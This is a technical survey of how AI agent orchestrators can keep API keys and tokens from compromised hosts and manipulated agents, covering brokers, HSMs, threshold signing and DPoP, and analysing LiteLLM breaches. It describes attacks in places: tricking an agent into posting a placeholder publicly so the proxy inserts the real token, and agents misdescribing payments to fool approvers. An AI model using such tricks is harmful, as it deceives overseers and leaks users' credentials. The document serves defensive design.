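An attacker who gets *K*₂ and *c*₂ in April recovers the same token that the March runs used. To protect those runs, the operator has to replace *s* itself, and the service has to stop accepting the old value. Yu and colleagues separate these two kinds of rotation and claim protection for past credentials only where the outside service supports revocation.

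#### Entering a credential

A credential can be exposed before it reaches storage, as when a user pastes a key into a chat. Kenney and colleagues point out that copies can also end up in the agent's memory and in code it writes. OpenClaw lets the agent request a credential through a separate prompt, so the value doesn't enter the conversation. MCP forbids servers from requesting secrets through its ordinary forms and has them send the user to a web page instead.

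These methods keep the value from the model. But if the compromised host serves the prompt or web page, an attacker with root access can read whatever the user types. To prevent this, the user's device would have to encrypt the credential with the public key of a component outside the attacker's control. The device must also get the right public key. Yu and colleagues analyse the same problem for approvals sent from a phone. If an attacker can substitute their own public key, the phone encrypts the message for the attacker.

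#### Tokens in responses

Using one credential often produces another. A GitHub App signs a statement with its private key and receives an access token in return, and a login can return a session cookie. If a secure device holds the app's private key but GitHub's reply goes to the host, an attacker with root access there can copy the token and use it until it expires.

Yu and colleagues' protocol guarantees that the custodian won't return any of its stored secrets to the agent. The guarantee doesn't cover new credentials in a service's response, which Yu and colleagues leave to the operator's rules. A component that protects the original credential therefore needs to examine responses and withhold any new tokens from the agent. Jin and colleagues' broker removes credentials from responses before passing them on. Finding a credential is easy when the service returns it in a documented field,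 and harder when it might appear anywhere in a page of text.

#### Limits on use

A credential that nobody can copy may still have permission to delete a database. Whatever holds it needs rules about which operations to perform, how often and until when. Yu and colleagues have the user approve an exact operation *o*, which specifies the action, the target, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian supplies a random number *r*, which it will accept only once. Leaving out a fixed label, the user's device then signs

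*β* = H(*r* ‖ H(*o*)),

where H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ joins two values. The custodian recomputes *β* from the operation it receives. If the host has changed the recipient or the amount since the user approved it, the result differs and the signature check fails.

This works only if the user sees the real operation. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The user approves, and the device correctly signs the real operation. In the paper's formal model, an approval screen that shows the agent's description passes the signature test but fails the test of whether the user approved the actual effect. Trusted software has to generate the description from the operation.

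Few existing systems combine limits like these with secrecy. Yu and colleagues used public documentation to compare their protocol with nine other systems. None of the four secret managers and credential proxies tied the user's approval to a specific operation, and none of the five systems for delegating authority to agents kept reusable credentials away from the agent. Yu and colleagues wrote the criteria themselves, so their protocol's better score proves little. But the gap they found is plausible, since the two groups of systems address different problems.

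#### Revocation

No secrecy measure is certain to work, so someone must be able to revoke a credential. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces an attack on an AI gateway to an internal key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The key led to three stolen GitHub tokens and then to a malicious release on 21 October. Revoking the key in May or June could have stopped the attack.

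Deleting a credential from the platform that stores it does not revoke it. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not remove the risk, because the stolen secrets might still give access to production systems. Trend Micro notes that replacing a variable also leaves the old value in earlier Vercel deployments until the customer redeploys them. The customer has to revoke the old credential with the service that issued it, and redeploy so that programs receive the new one.

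### The blind doorkeeper

An attacker may not need to read a key to get what it protects. text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on its Defender security software, illustrates this with a tenant whose apartment keys keep getting stolen. The tenant has a single new key made and gives it to a doorkeeper who always wears it. Nobody can copy the key any more, but the tenant hasn't told the doorkeeper whom to let in, so he opens the door for any thief who asks.

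An enclave can prevent malware on the same computer from reading a private key but still let the malware use it. For example, the malware could send the enclave a ciphertext and get back the plaintext, or have it sign a message the attacker chose.

The post considers three ways for the enclave to recognise legitimate requests. The application could sign its requests, but the malware could steal or use the signing key. The enclave could instead inspect the calling application, but to do this reliably, it would have to compare all the application's code with a known good copy. An attacker could still change the code between the check and the request, and harmless accessibility or security tools that add code to other programs would cause false alarms. Finally, the enclave could ask the user, but on Windows, code in an enclave can't display anything, and even if it could, malware outside the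 enclave could disguise the dialogue.

A second device avoids some of these problems. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the user can review the operation on a phone and approve it with a passkey, a signing key that the phone will use but not reveal. A compromised host can propose a malicious payment but can't produce the user's signature. The user can still approve something harmful by mistake, and an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day will probably get careless answers. Yu and colleagues leave open how burdensome approvals would be in realistic use.

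A user can reduce the number of prompts by approving unlimited uses until a set time, for example to let an agent read an inbox. Within those limits, an attacker on the host can read the whole inbox, because the custodian, like the doorkeeper, cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the agent's.

### What preventing extraction gains

If the attacker can misuse a credential in place, it is fair to ask whether keeping its value secret accomplishes much. One gain is time. Suppose an attacker controls the host until *t*₁ and the issuer revokes the credential at *t*ᵣ. An attacker who has extracted it can use it until *t*ᵣ. One who can only misuse it through the host has to stop at whichever of *t*₁ and *t*ᵣ comes first. Preventing extraction therefore removes

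max(0, *t*ᵣ − *t*₁)

from the period of possible misuse.

Most of the damage from a stolen key can come after the intruder has been removed from the host. In the case Read and McCarthy followed, the thief waited four days before using a stolen key heavily. If the key had been impossible to extract, removing the intruder within those four days would have prevented almost all of the 800,000 calls. But if an attacker needs only ten minutes to delete a database and the operator takes a day to notice, making the key impossible to extract doesn't prevent the deletion.

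Preventing extraction also makes a broker's limits on use enforceable. A broker might allow only 100 model calls an hour, but an attacker who extracts the API key can call the provider directly, subject only to the provider's limits. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the theft of an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

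The blog post on the doorkeeper adds that misusing a key in place is easier to detect than misusing a stolen copy. Financial firms monitor some employees' computers closely, so a dishonest employee who must use a key on such a computer is more likely to get caught than one who can take it home. The same applies to hardware that holds the signing keys for software releases. For an agent, this benefit depends on keeping the logs off the compromised host, because root could alter them there.

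Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after putting credentials in their company's vault, multiplying ratings of likelihood and impact for a maximum of 25. The score for finding credentials in the agent's environment fell from 20 to 4, prompt injection from 25 to 12, and excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements by the vendor's own researchers, but the small change for permissions makes sense because a vault doesn't reduce what a credential can do. An agent that never holds the credential can still use it to carry out destructive operations that the service permits.

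These gains disappear when the attacker can obtain another credential by misusing a secret in place. Each decryption by a key service can give the attacker an API key to take away, as apparently happened at Railway. The same is true if an agent has permission to create access tokens or add new users. The attacker can create their own credential with a single request, and that credential may keep working after the operator removes them from the host and revokes the original.

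## Credential brokers that add the secret outside the agent

A credential broker holds credentials in a separate service and adds them to an agent's approved requests. The agent gets a placeholder or session token that no outside service would accept, so neither a manipulated model nor code in the sandbox has a usable secret to leak. An attacker with root on the orchestrator host is harder to stop, and how much they can do depends on where the broker runs and how it checks that a request comes from an agent.

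### One request through a broker

Take an agent that opens an issue on GitHub with a command-line program in its sandbox. The operator has stored a GitHub token in the broker, and the sandbox's `GITHUB_TOKEN` variable contains a random placeholder. Products differ in the details, but a request typically goes through these steps:

1. The program puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header and sends the request. The sandbox's network settings direct it to the broker.
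2. The broker works out which sandbox sent the request from a session token, a client certificate or the network connection. The placeholder alone would be weak proof, because anyone who had read it could send it.
3. The broker checks whether its policy lets this sandbox use this credential for this service. It has to check the server that it will itself connect to, since the program can write any server name it likes in the request.
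4. The broker fetches the GitHub token from a vault, using its own login.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the token.
6. It opens a new TLS connection, checks that the server has a valid certificate for GitHub, and sends the request.
7. It reads GitHub's response, removes any credentials it recognises and returns the rest to the sandbox.

The broker can't replace the placeholder without decrypting the request. TLS gives the programs at the two ends of a connection a key that no program between them has. If the sandbox's TLS connection ran all the way to GitHub, a proxy in between could usually identify the server but couldn't read the headers. If the proxy changed the encrypted bytes without decrypting them, TLS would let GitHub detect and reject the change.

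The broker therefore has to terminate TLS, which means acting as the far end of the sandbox's connection and starting a second connection of its own. Let *m*(*p*) be the request with the placeholder and *m*(*s*) the same request with the real secret. The two connections carry

*c*₁ = Enc(*k*₁, *m*(*p*)) and *c*₂ = Enc(*k*₂, *m*(*s*)),

where the sandbox and the broker share *k*₁, and the broker and GitHub share *k*₂.

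The program in the sandbox addresses its requests to GitHub, so the broker has to present a certificate in GitHub's name. To make this work, operators create a private certificate authority and configure the sandbox to trust it. Programs that accept only GitHub's own certificate will not connect. If the program addresses its requests to the broker by name instead, an ordinary certificate is enough.

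In both arrangements, the broker handles every request and response in plaintext, and its logs can leak them. LiteLLM's gateway gives programs one interface to many AI providers and adds the provider's key to each call. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that the gateway could copy the plaintext `Authorization` header into its spending logs and monitoring traces when a customer's filter returned the full data of a request.

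### CB4A: proxying or short-lived tokens

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a general design for such brokers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Hartman submitted it as an individual, so it has no standing as a standard, and this version was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

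In the draft's proxy model, the broker adds the real credential and forwards the request, as in the steps above. In its minting model, the broker uses the long-lived credential to get a narrower, short-lived token from the service and gives it to the agent, which calls the service directly. Hartman recommends minting wherever the service supports it. A proxy adds a network hop to every call and must handle each service's format, and if it fails, all the agents that depend on it stop. For services that accept only long-lived keys, the draft permits but discourages having the broker give the agent the real key and schedule its revocation.

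Hartman prefers minting for mostly operational reasons, but a proxy protects better against a compromised host, mainly because it handles every request. It can limit the agent to ten messages a minute, for example, or refuse a message to the wrong person. With minting, an attacker with root can copy the token from memory, along with the agent's private key that Hartman would tie it to. The token soon expires, after 60 seconds in the draft's example, but until then the attacker can make as many calls as the service accepts, and the broker can detect them only by monitoring the service's logs.

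#### Separating approval from issuing

The draft also divides the broker into two parts, and according to Hartman, "compromise of one does not yield the other." A policy decision point examines requests and signs approvals but has no access to credentials. A credential delivery point reads credentials and mints tokens but is supposed to act only on signed approvals.

That is true only in a narrow sense. An attacker who controls the approving part can't read the long-lived credentials, but can approve any request and have the issuing part mint a token for it. An attacker who controls the issuing part doesn't need approvals, because that part's own login opens the vault. Hartman concedes that a credential is exposed in memory during minting and requires the issuing part to erase it immediately, but this doesn't help if the attacker can fetch it again. The vault could prevent repeat fetches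 without approval by checking the signed approval itself before releasing a credential.

The division is still useful because the approving part has to process requests that an attacker may have written, and a flaw there no longer exposes the stored keys directly.

Hartman's approving part grants low-risk requests automatically, in under 10 milliseconds, if they fit the agent's usual behaviour. It sends riskier requests to a person, and treats silence as refusal after five minutes by default. Destructive or administrative requests need a person with a security key. Each request contains a written justification that the approving software must ignore, and Hartman concludes that a compromised agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive one. But the draft shows the justification to the person reviewing a riskier request. An attacker could use it to mislead them, just as a false description misleads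 the user in *Approve What, Exactly?*

*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), another Internet-Draft, aims like CB4A to keep the underlying OAuth tokens from agents, but it combines existing mechanisms without defining new token formats.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs

Many brokers protect credentials only from the sandbox. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the harness doesn't receive credentials either, because a separate proxy adds them to calls to MCP tools. Anthropic had considered giving the agent narrower tokens but objected that this assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, which may stop being true as the model improves.

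Access for Git, the version-control program, works differently. Anthropic describes using a repository's access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, and adding the token to the sandbox's Git settings. If this description is literal, code in the sandbox could read the token. *Managed Agents*, a guide to the service's tools, instead describes a Git proxy that adds the token after a request leaves the sandbox.

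For other programs, the service puts placeholders in the sandbox's environment variables, as Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains. OpenAI offers nearly the same arrangement for its hosted agents, with some differences:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the placeholder works | Request headers, body or both | Request headers |
| Permitted destinations | Listed hosts, or any host | Exact host names, over HTTPS on two ports |
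| Sandboxes run by the customer | Customer can run its own substituting proxy | Not supported |
| Replacing a secret during a session | Running sessions pick up the new value | Customer must start a new session |

Anthropic strongly recommends listing the hosts permitted for each credential. If a credential works with any host, code in the sandbox can send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy will replace it with the real secret. The attacker can then steal the credential, even though the proxy is meant to limit them to misusing it from inside the sandbox.

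OpenAI doesn't let customers change the permitted hosts of an existing credential. They have to create a new one, which requires the secret. Anthropic similarly fixes the address of the MCP server and the address to which it sends refresh tokens. These restrictions prevent an attacker who steals the customer's API key from redirecting a stored credential to their own server.

If a credential is stolen, the customer has to revoke it with its issuer and end running sessions. OpenAI warns that deleting the stored copy neither revokes the credential nor ends those sessions.

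### Where the broker runs

No one has published a test of these designs against an attacker with root access to the orchestrator host, but where the broker keeps and uses its secrets determines what that attacker can reach.

| Broker's location | What root on the orchestrator host can copy | What still limits root |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the orchestrator's process | Everything the broker can fetch | Nothing on the host |
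| Separate process on the same host | Everything the broker can fetch | Nothing on the host |
| Separate host, same operator | The host's login to the broker, and any tokens the broker hands out | The broker's policy |
| Another company's service | The customer's API key for the service, and any tokens it hands out | The service's policy |

A broker that runs in the orchestrator's own process hides secrets from the model but from little else, because any package the process loads can read them. For example, HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a malicious version of LiteLLM's gateway that ran as soon as a program loaded the gateway's server module.

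Running the broker as a separate process under its own user account protects it from the sandbox and from many flaws in the orchestrator. It doesn't stop an attacker with root, a case Jin and colleagues excluded from their broker's security claims. Hartman describes running every part of CB4A on one personal computer and calls the trust model "identical to enterprise". That may be true for a manipulated agent, but it isn't for an attacker with root, because on a single machine the draft replaces its hardware-backed vault with an encrypted local store that the broker must be able to decrypt there.

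Putting the broker on a separate host is the first placement that keeps stored credentials out of reach of root on the orchestrator host. It works only if the orchestrator host has no other way into the broker. If the same deployment key can update both machines, root on the orchestrator host can install altered software on the broker's host. The network restrictions, like the logs, have to be outside the orchestrator host, because root can change that host's firewall.

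If another company runs the broker, an attacker on the customer's host has even less chance of reaching the stored credentials. But the customer then depends on that company's staff and security, and such companies can be breached, as Zeabur and Vercel were. Sometimes a third company also handles the credentials. Anthropic reports that when its agents use Vercel's sandboxes, Vercel's firewall adds the credentials as requests leave the sandbox. Running the broker in an enclave could also keep the credentials from the company that runs the machine.

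### Approved requests from an attacker

A broker on another machine can check the orchestrator host only through what the host sends it. Hartman's design gives each agent session a certificate that names the user and the session and lasts an hour by default. The certificates come from SPIRE, software that issues identities to programs. A SPIRE component on the host checks which program is requesting a certificate, but it relies on the operating system for that information, and an attacker with root controls the operating system. The attacker can either copy a running agent's private key or disguise another program as the agent and request a new certificate.

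In Hartman's sample request, an agent asks to post a weekly summary in a company's `#engineering` channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker with root can send the same request, signed with the agent's key. The approving part checks the agent's identity, the channel, the action and the agent's past behaviour, and all of them match. The issuing part returns a token that works for 60 seconds, and the attacker uses it to post a link to a fake login page. The log records an approved request from the correct agent, with a justification about the weekly summary.

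Hartman describes this attacker as able to submit requests but not approve them. When the broker approves a request automatically, there is no practical difference between submitting it and approving it. A proxy could at least inspect the message itself, but it is hard to write a rule that blocks the attacker's link and allows ordinary ones.

Credentials from finished runs are also at risk if the broker accepts the orchestrator's reports of current runs without checking them. An attacker could report a new run for a user whose agent last ran in March and then use that user's credentials. To prevent this, something outside the host has to confirm that the user started the run. The user's device could do this, or it could approve each sensitive operation, as in Yu and colleagues' protocol.

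Customers of a hosted service face the same problem on their own servers. A customer's application uses an API key to start each agent session and names the vaults the session may use. An attacker who controls the application's server can start a session with a user's vault and tell the agent what to do. If the key has permission to list vaults, the attacker doesn't need to know their identifiers in advance.

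The operator can stop these requests by blocking the host's login to the broker. With a proxy, the host never received the long-lived credentials, so the attacker can no longer use them unless a response contained one.

### Where substitution fails

A service can return the secret that the broker added to the request. Some servers repeat request headers in their replies for debugging. Kenney and colleagues' probes found no token in such replies, but that result depends on the services and the vault's settings. Anthropic's placeholders work only on outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges a stored secret for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. A broker can search responses for the exact value of each secret, but it may miss a copy that the service has encoded or split across fields.

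Substitution in the request body makes a secret easier to extract. An attacker could persuade the agent to open a public GitHub issue with the placeholder in its text. If GitHub is a permitted host, the proxy would presumably insert the real token, and anyone could then read it in the issue. Anthropic warns that the body is more exposed than the headers, but allows substitution in both by default. Limiting substitution to headers helps, but some storage services save custom headers with a file and return them later. Allowing it only in the header where the service expects the credential would be safer.

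Replacing a placeholder with the real secret doesn't work when a program uses the secret in a calculation. For example, a program signs many requests to Amazon's cloud with its secret key. If it has only the placeholder, it computes the wrong signature, and replacing the placeholder later doesn't correct it. The broker would have to compute the signature itself, after any other changes to the request. OpenAI instead suggests keeping such credentials in the customer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. This hides the key from the agent, but the key is still on the orchestrator host if the application runs there.

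Protocols other than HTTP have similar problems. In a common PostgreSQL login method, the client proves that it knows the password by answering a random challenge, so the traffic contains no password to replace. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, can authenticate the client with a signature that is valid only for that connection. OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS. To cover databases and SSH, a broker has to log in to each server itself and relay the agent's commands.

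Each added protocol requires more code that handles input from a possibly hostile agent. Even the code that checks a caller's key can be vulnerable. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in its gateway's key check that let attackers insert commands into a database query.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker protects many hosts by keeping their secrets in one store, which makes the store a better target. Whether this reduces the overall risk depends partly on how many hosts would otherwise hold the same keys. Imagine 50 hosts, each with an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year. If they all hold the same ten keys, the chance that an attacker gets those keys is

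1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A broker that also has a 2% chance of compromise would reduce this to 2%. But if each host has ten keys of its own, the expected loss is ten keys a year with or without the broker, and a break-in at the broker exposes all 500 at once. The broker then reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to break into than an ordinary host.

#### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM's gateway stores its users' keys for many AI providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to a security scanner in the company's build system. The added code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes login tokens. The official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its components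 to specific versions.

LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but warns anyone who installed the gateway from PyPI before 16:00. The later time matches Dholakia and Jaff's account in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00.

Hartman cites larger figures for the attackers' campaign as a whole: more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither figure appears in LiteLLM's notice, and neither measures the losses from LiteLLM's packages.

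#### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM's second breach happened because the company exposed the master key to an agent orchestrator in May and failed to revoke it. LiteLLM had built the orchestrator as an experiment in which agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. According to Wang, the orchestrator held a GitHub token for this work that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to get into the orchestrator and extract the token. The stolen credential was stored in software that ran agents, whereas Railway's breach involved a build system.

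The attacker used the owner's token to collect two engineers' tokens by running jobs in LiteLLM's build system. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates these jobs to 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that evening and reports that the attacker deleted the records within minutes. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

On 21 October the attacker tried to redirect LiteLLM's release process to a malicious copy of the code. This change needed other engineers' approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch that requirement off. A release normally also needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two. Wang points out that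 someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. This time the official Docker images were malicious too, and they remained available until 14:20. LiteLLM's own system had built and signed the release, so checking the signature would not have exposed the malware. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the malware ran whenever any Python program started. It took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database and, on cloud machines, requested the credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine.

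The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims may be much lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release. But the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials for access to AI models within about four and a half hours of the upload.

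A separate broker could have limited this attack near the start. If it had allowed LiteLLM's agents only to propose changes, someone with the orchestrator's master key could have proposed malicious code but could not have copied the owner's token. A token with permission only to propose changes would have given much the same protection without a broker. A broker did not protect people who installed the malicious release, because the malware was running inside it.

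## Keys that cannot be exported and tokens tied to them

Malware could copy keys from LiteLLM's gateway because the gateway needs them in its memory. A separate device can instead hold a private signing key, sign messages on request and never output the key, so even an attacker with root on the orchestrator host can't copy it. Some services also issue access tokens that work only with a fresh signature from such a key, so a copied token is useless by itself. But while attackers remain on the host, they can request signatures just as the orchestrator does.

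### Signing without releasing the key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant card or appliance that generates, stores and uses keys. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that does much the same for a single computer. Cloud providers offer key services that programs call over the network. These services usually keep their keys in HSMs.

Programs commonly use HSMs through PKCS #11, a programming interface from OASIS, an industry standards body. Signing takes a few steps:

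1. The operator has the device generate a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The device outputs only *pk*, which the operator registers with the outside service.
2. The orchestrator logs in to the device with a PIN and looks up the key. The device returns a handle, a number that refers to the key but reveals nothing about it.
3. The orchestrator sends the handle and a message *m*.
4. The device computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) internally and returns *s*.

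A TPM has little storage, so the computer's disk usually holds each key encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally. Someone who steals the disk can't use the key, because no other chip can decrypt it. With a cloud key service, the host identifies itself with its cloud login instead of a PIN.

The device can't protect copies that existed before the key reached it. GitHub, for example, generates the private keys for its apps and provides them as files, so the operator has to import each file and then delete every copy of it. An auditor can find imported keys by checking a PKCS #11 attribute that is true only for keys the device generated itself.

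### What "sensitive" and "extractable" forbid

According to OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025), a key marked "sensitive" can't leave the device in plaintext, and an "unextractable" key can't leave it even in encrypted form. Making a key unextractable also blocks plaintext export, whatever its "sensitive" setting:

| Sensitive | Extractable | Export in plaintext | Export in encrypted form |
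|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Yes or no | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Encrypted export, or wrapping, lets operators back up keys or move them to another device. It can also let an attacker extract a key *sk* that is sensitive but extractable. If the attacker can load their own wrapping key *k* into the device, they can ask it for Enc(*k*, *sk*) and decrypt the result elsewhere. This doesn't break the "sensitive" rule, because the device never outputs *sk* in plaintext. An operator can prevent the attack by making *sk* unextractable, or by allowing only wrapping keys that an administrator has marked as trusted. Entrust, an HSM maker, describes the second option as a guard against the use of untrusted keys to remove others from the device.

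An attacker can't switch these protections off, because a key marked sensitive or unextractable stays that way. But the operator has to set them correctly at the start. Secret keys are not sensitive by default in the OASIS specification, while keys in Alibaba Cloud's HSM service are.

The settings also don't guarantee that the key is held in hardware. OASIS notes that a PKCS #11 "device" can be an ordinary process on a server. Such a process may refuse every request to export a key labeled "unextractable", but root can still read the key from the process's memory.

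With a real HSM, the host can still misuse the key. OASIS warns that a rogue program on the operating system can capture the PIN or change the commands that reach the device. Neither attack reveals a sensitive key, but PKCS #11 doesn't restrict which supported operations the user may perform after login. Requiring the PIN for every signature helps if a person types it on the device's own keypad, but an unattended agent would need the PIN stored on the host.

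### Why passwords and API keys are different

A request that authenticates with a password or API key has to contain it, so a device that held the key or password would have to give it to the host for every request.

Encrypting the API key with a non-exportable key doesn't protect it from a compromised host, because the host gets the plaintext whenever it uses the device to decrypt it, as with the key services described earlier. PKCS #11 has separate permissions for signing, decrypting and unwrapping, so an operator can at least prevent the host from using a signing key for anything else.

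Some services, including Amazon's cloud, share a secret *s* with the client, which authenticates each message *m* by sending a keyed hash, MAC(*s*, *m*), rather than the secret itself. An HSM could hold the secret and compute the hash if it supports the service's exact calculation and keeps any intermediate keys inside.

### Splitting a key between two machines

Threshold signing splits a private key into shares, and several machines must use their shares to produce a signature. In a two-party version, the orchestrator host holds one share and a co-signing server holds the other. The arithmetic is simplest with RSA, the type of key that GitHub Apps use.

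An RSA public key consists of a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and an exponent *u*. The private key is another exponent, *d*. The signature on a hashed message *h* is

*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *N*,

and a service accepts it if *s*ᵘ mod *N* = *h*. To split the key, a trusted machine picks a random share *a* and computes *b* so that *a* + *b* equals *d*, ignoring multiples of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The host computes *h*ᵃ, the co-signer computes *h*ᵇ, and the host multiplies the results:

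*h*ᵃ × *h*ᵇ = *h*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *h*ᵈ (mod *N*).

For example, if *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, then *N* = 33 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20. With *u* = 3, the private exponent is *d* = 7. The shares could be 12 and 15, because their sum, 27, is 7 more than 20. To sign *h* = 2, the host computes 2¹² mod 33 = 4 and the co-signer computes 2¹⁵ mod 33 = 32. Their product is 128, which is 29 modulo 33. The service computes 29³ mod 33 = 2, which matches *h*, so it accepts the signature. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and real programs pad the hash before signing.

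An attacker with root on the host gets the share 12 but can't sign anything without the co-signer. An attacker who compromises only the co-signer also lacks the full key. The machine that split the key must have erased it. Alternatively, the two machines can generate their shares together so that the full key never exists.

The machines can also replace their shares without changing the public key. They agree on a random number *r*, and the host switches to *a* + *r* and the co-signer to *b* − *r*. If an attacker copied the host's share in March and breaks into the co-signer after the shares are replaced in April, the two stolen shares don't add up to *d*. This works only if nobody has kept the co-signer's old share in a backup.

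An attacker with root on the host can still send the co-signer messages to sign. The co-signer can refuse suspicious messages only if it receives them in full, since a hash doesn't show their contents.

### Tying an access token to a key

A program that logs in with a signature usually gets a bearer token in return, and an attacker on the host can copy that token. A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one such scheme in RFC 9449, an internet standard. It works like this:

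1. The client creates a key pair, *sk* and *pk*.
2. When it asks for an access token, it attaches a proof, a short document that contains *pk* and a signature made with *sk*.
3. The issuer checks the signature and ties the token to H(*pk*), a hash of the public key. The hash can be inside the token or in the issuer's records.
4. For every request that uses the token, the client signs a new proof and sends it in a separate header.

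Such a request begins roughly as follows:

```
POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues
Authorization: DPoP ACCESS_TOKEN
DPoP: SIGNED_PROOF
```

The signed proof contains these fields:

| Field | Content | Misuse it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` | The request's method, such as POST | Using a proof for reading to write |
| `htu` | The address, without any query | Using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using the proof much later |
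| `jti` | A unique identifier | Using the proof twice |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with another token |
| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if the server requires one | Signing proofs far in advance |

The service verifies the signature and these fields. It also checks that the hash of the public key in the proof matches the one tied to the token. Without this check, a thief could use a stolen token by signing the proof with their own key.

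DPoP is particularly useful for protecting access tokens left in records of finished runs. An intruder who later finds a token in a log, checkpoint or backup can't use it without the private key. The record may also contain a proof, but servers are supposed to accept each proof only for seconds or minutes. During that time, a server can reject a proof whose identifier it has already seen, though Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address but not their lists of used identifiers.

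The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. An MCP server usually receives all tool calls at one address, so a signing device given only the proof couldn't distinguish a call that lists files from one that deletes them, and couldn't enforce a rule against deletion.

DPoP doesn't require special hardware. If the orchestrator keeps its binding key in ordinary memory, an attacker with root can copy the key along with the token and sign proofs on any machine. The binding then still protects tokens leaked in logs, but it doesn't stop this attacker.

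A service that doesn't know about DPoP can also undo the protection. Fett and colleagues require services that support both DPoP and bearer tokens to reject a DPoP token presented as a bearer token, but they expect services that don't know about DPoP to accept it.

### Certificate-bound tokens

An older method, RFC 8705, ties the token to a certificate instead. It uses mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate as well as the server, and signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the matching private key. awesome-everything's developer guide *Sender constrained tokens* explains that the issuer puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token, and the service compares it with the certificate on the connection.

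With mutual TLS, the client signs once per connection rather than once per request. The signature covers a random value that the server has just chosen, so an attacker can't prepare the signature in advance. TLS then protects everything sent on the connection, including request bodies. But a load balancer or broker that ends the TLS connection has to pass the certificate's details to the service behind it, while DPoP proofs are in ordinary headers, which are easier to forward.

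Certificate binding has a weakness on a compromised host even if the private key is in hardware. The host's memory contains the keys for open connections, and often a secret for resuming a closed connection without another client signature. An attacker who copies that secret might be able to resume the connection from elsewhere until the secret expires, so a cautious service operator would turn off resumption for these clients.

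### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a compromise ends at time *e*, and the issuer revokes the stolen credential at a later time *r*. In the worst case, the attacker has a bearer token issued just before *e*. If its lifetime is *L*, it works until the earlier of *e* + *L* and *r*, so the exposure period after the compromise is

min(*L*, *r* − *e*).

For an API key that never expires, the exposure period is *r* − *e*. Some services verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Revocation has no effect at those services, so the exposure period is *L*.

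A token tied to a non-exportable key should stop working for the attacker at *e*, because they can no longer get signatures, unless they had proofs signed in advance. The client writes the time in each proof, so an attacker with access to the signing device can request proofs dated for the next several hours and take them with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this on a work computer to avoid the bank's audit controls.

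Each proof contains a hash of one existing access token, so it is useless after that token expires. Until then, the attacker can use every proof they had time to request. The exposure period is again min(*L*, *r* − *e*), no shorter than for a bearer token.

Server nonces reduce it. The server sends the client an unpredictable value, which the client must include in its proofs, and stops accepting that value after a time *w*. The attacker can't sign proofs with values the server hasn't sent yet, so the exposure period is at most

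min(*w*, *L*, *r* − *e*).

If the operator revokes everything 24 hours after removing the attacker, the longest possible exposure after removal is:

| Stolen credential | Longest exposure after removal |
|---|---|
| API key with no expiry | 24 hours |
| Six-month bearer refresh token, with whatever the client needs to use it | 24 hours |
| Eight-hour bearer access token | 8 hours |
| Eight-hour bound token, no nonces | 8 hours |
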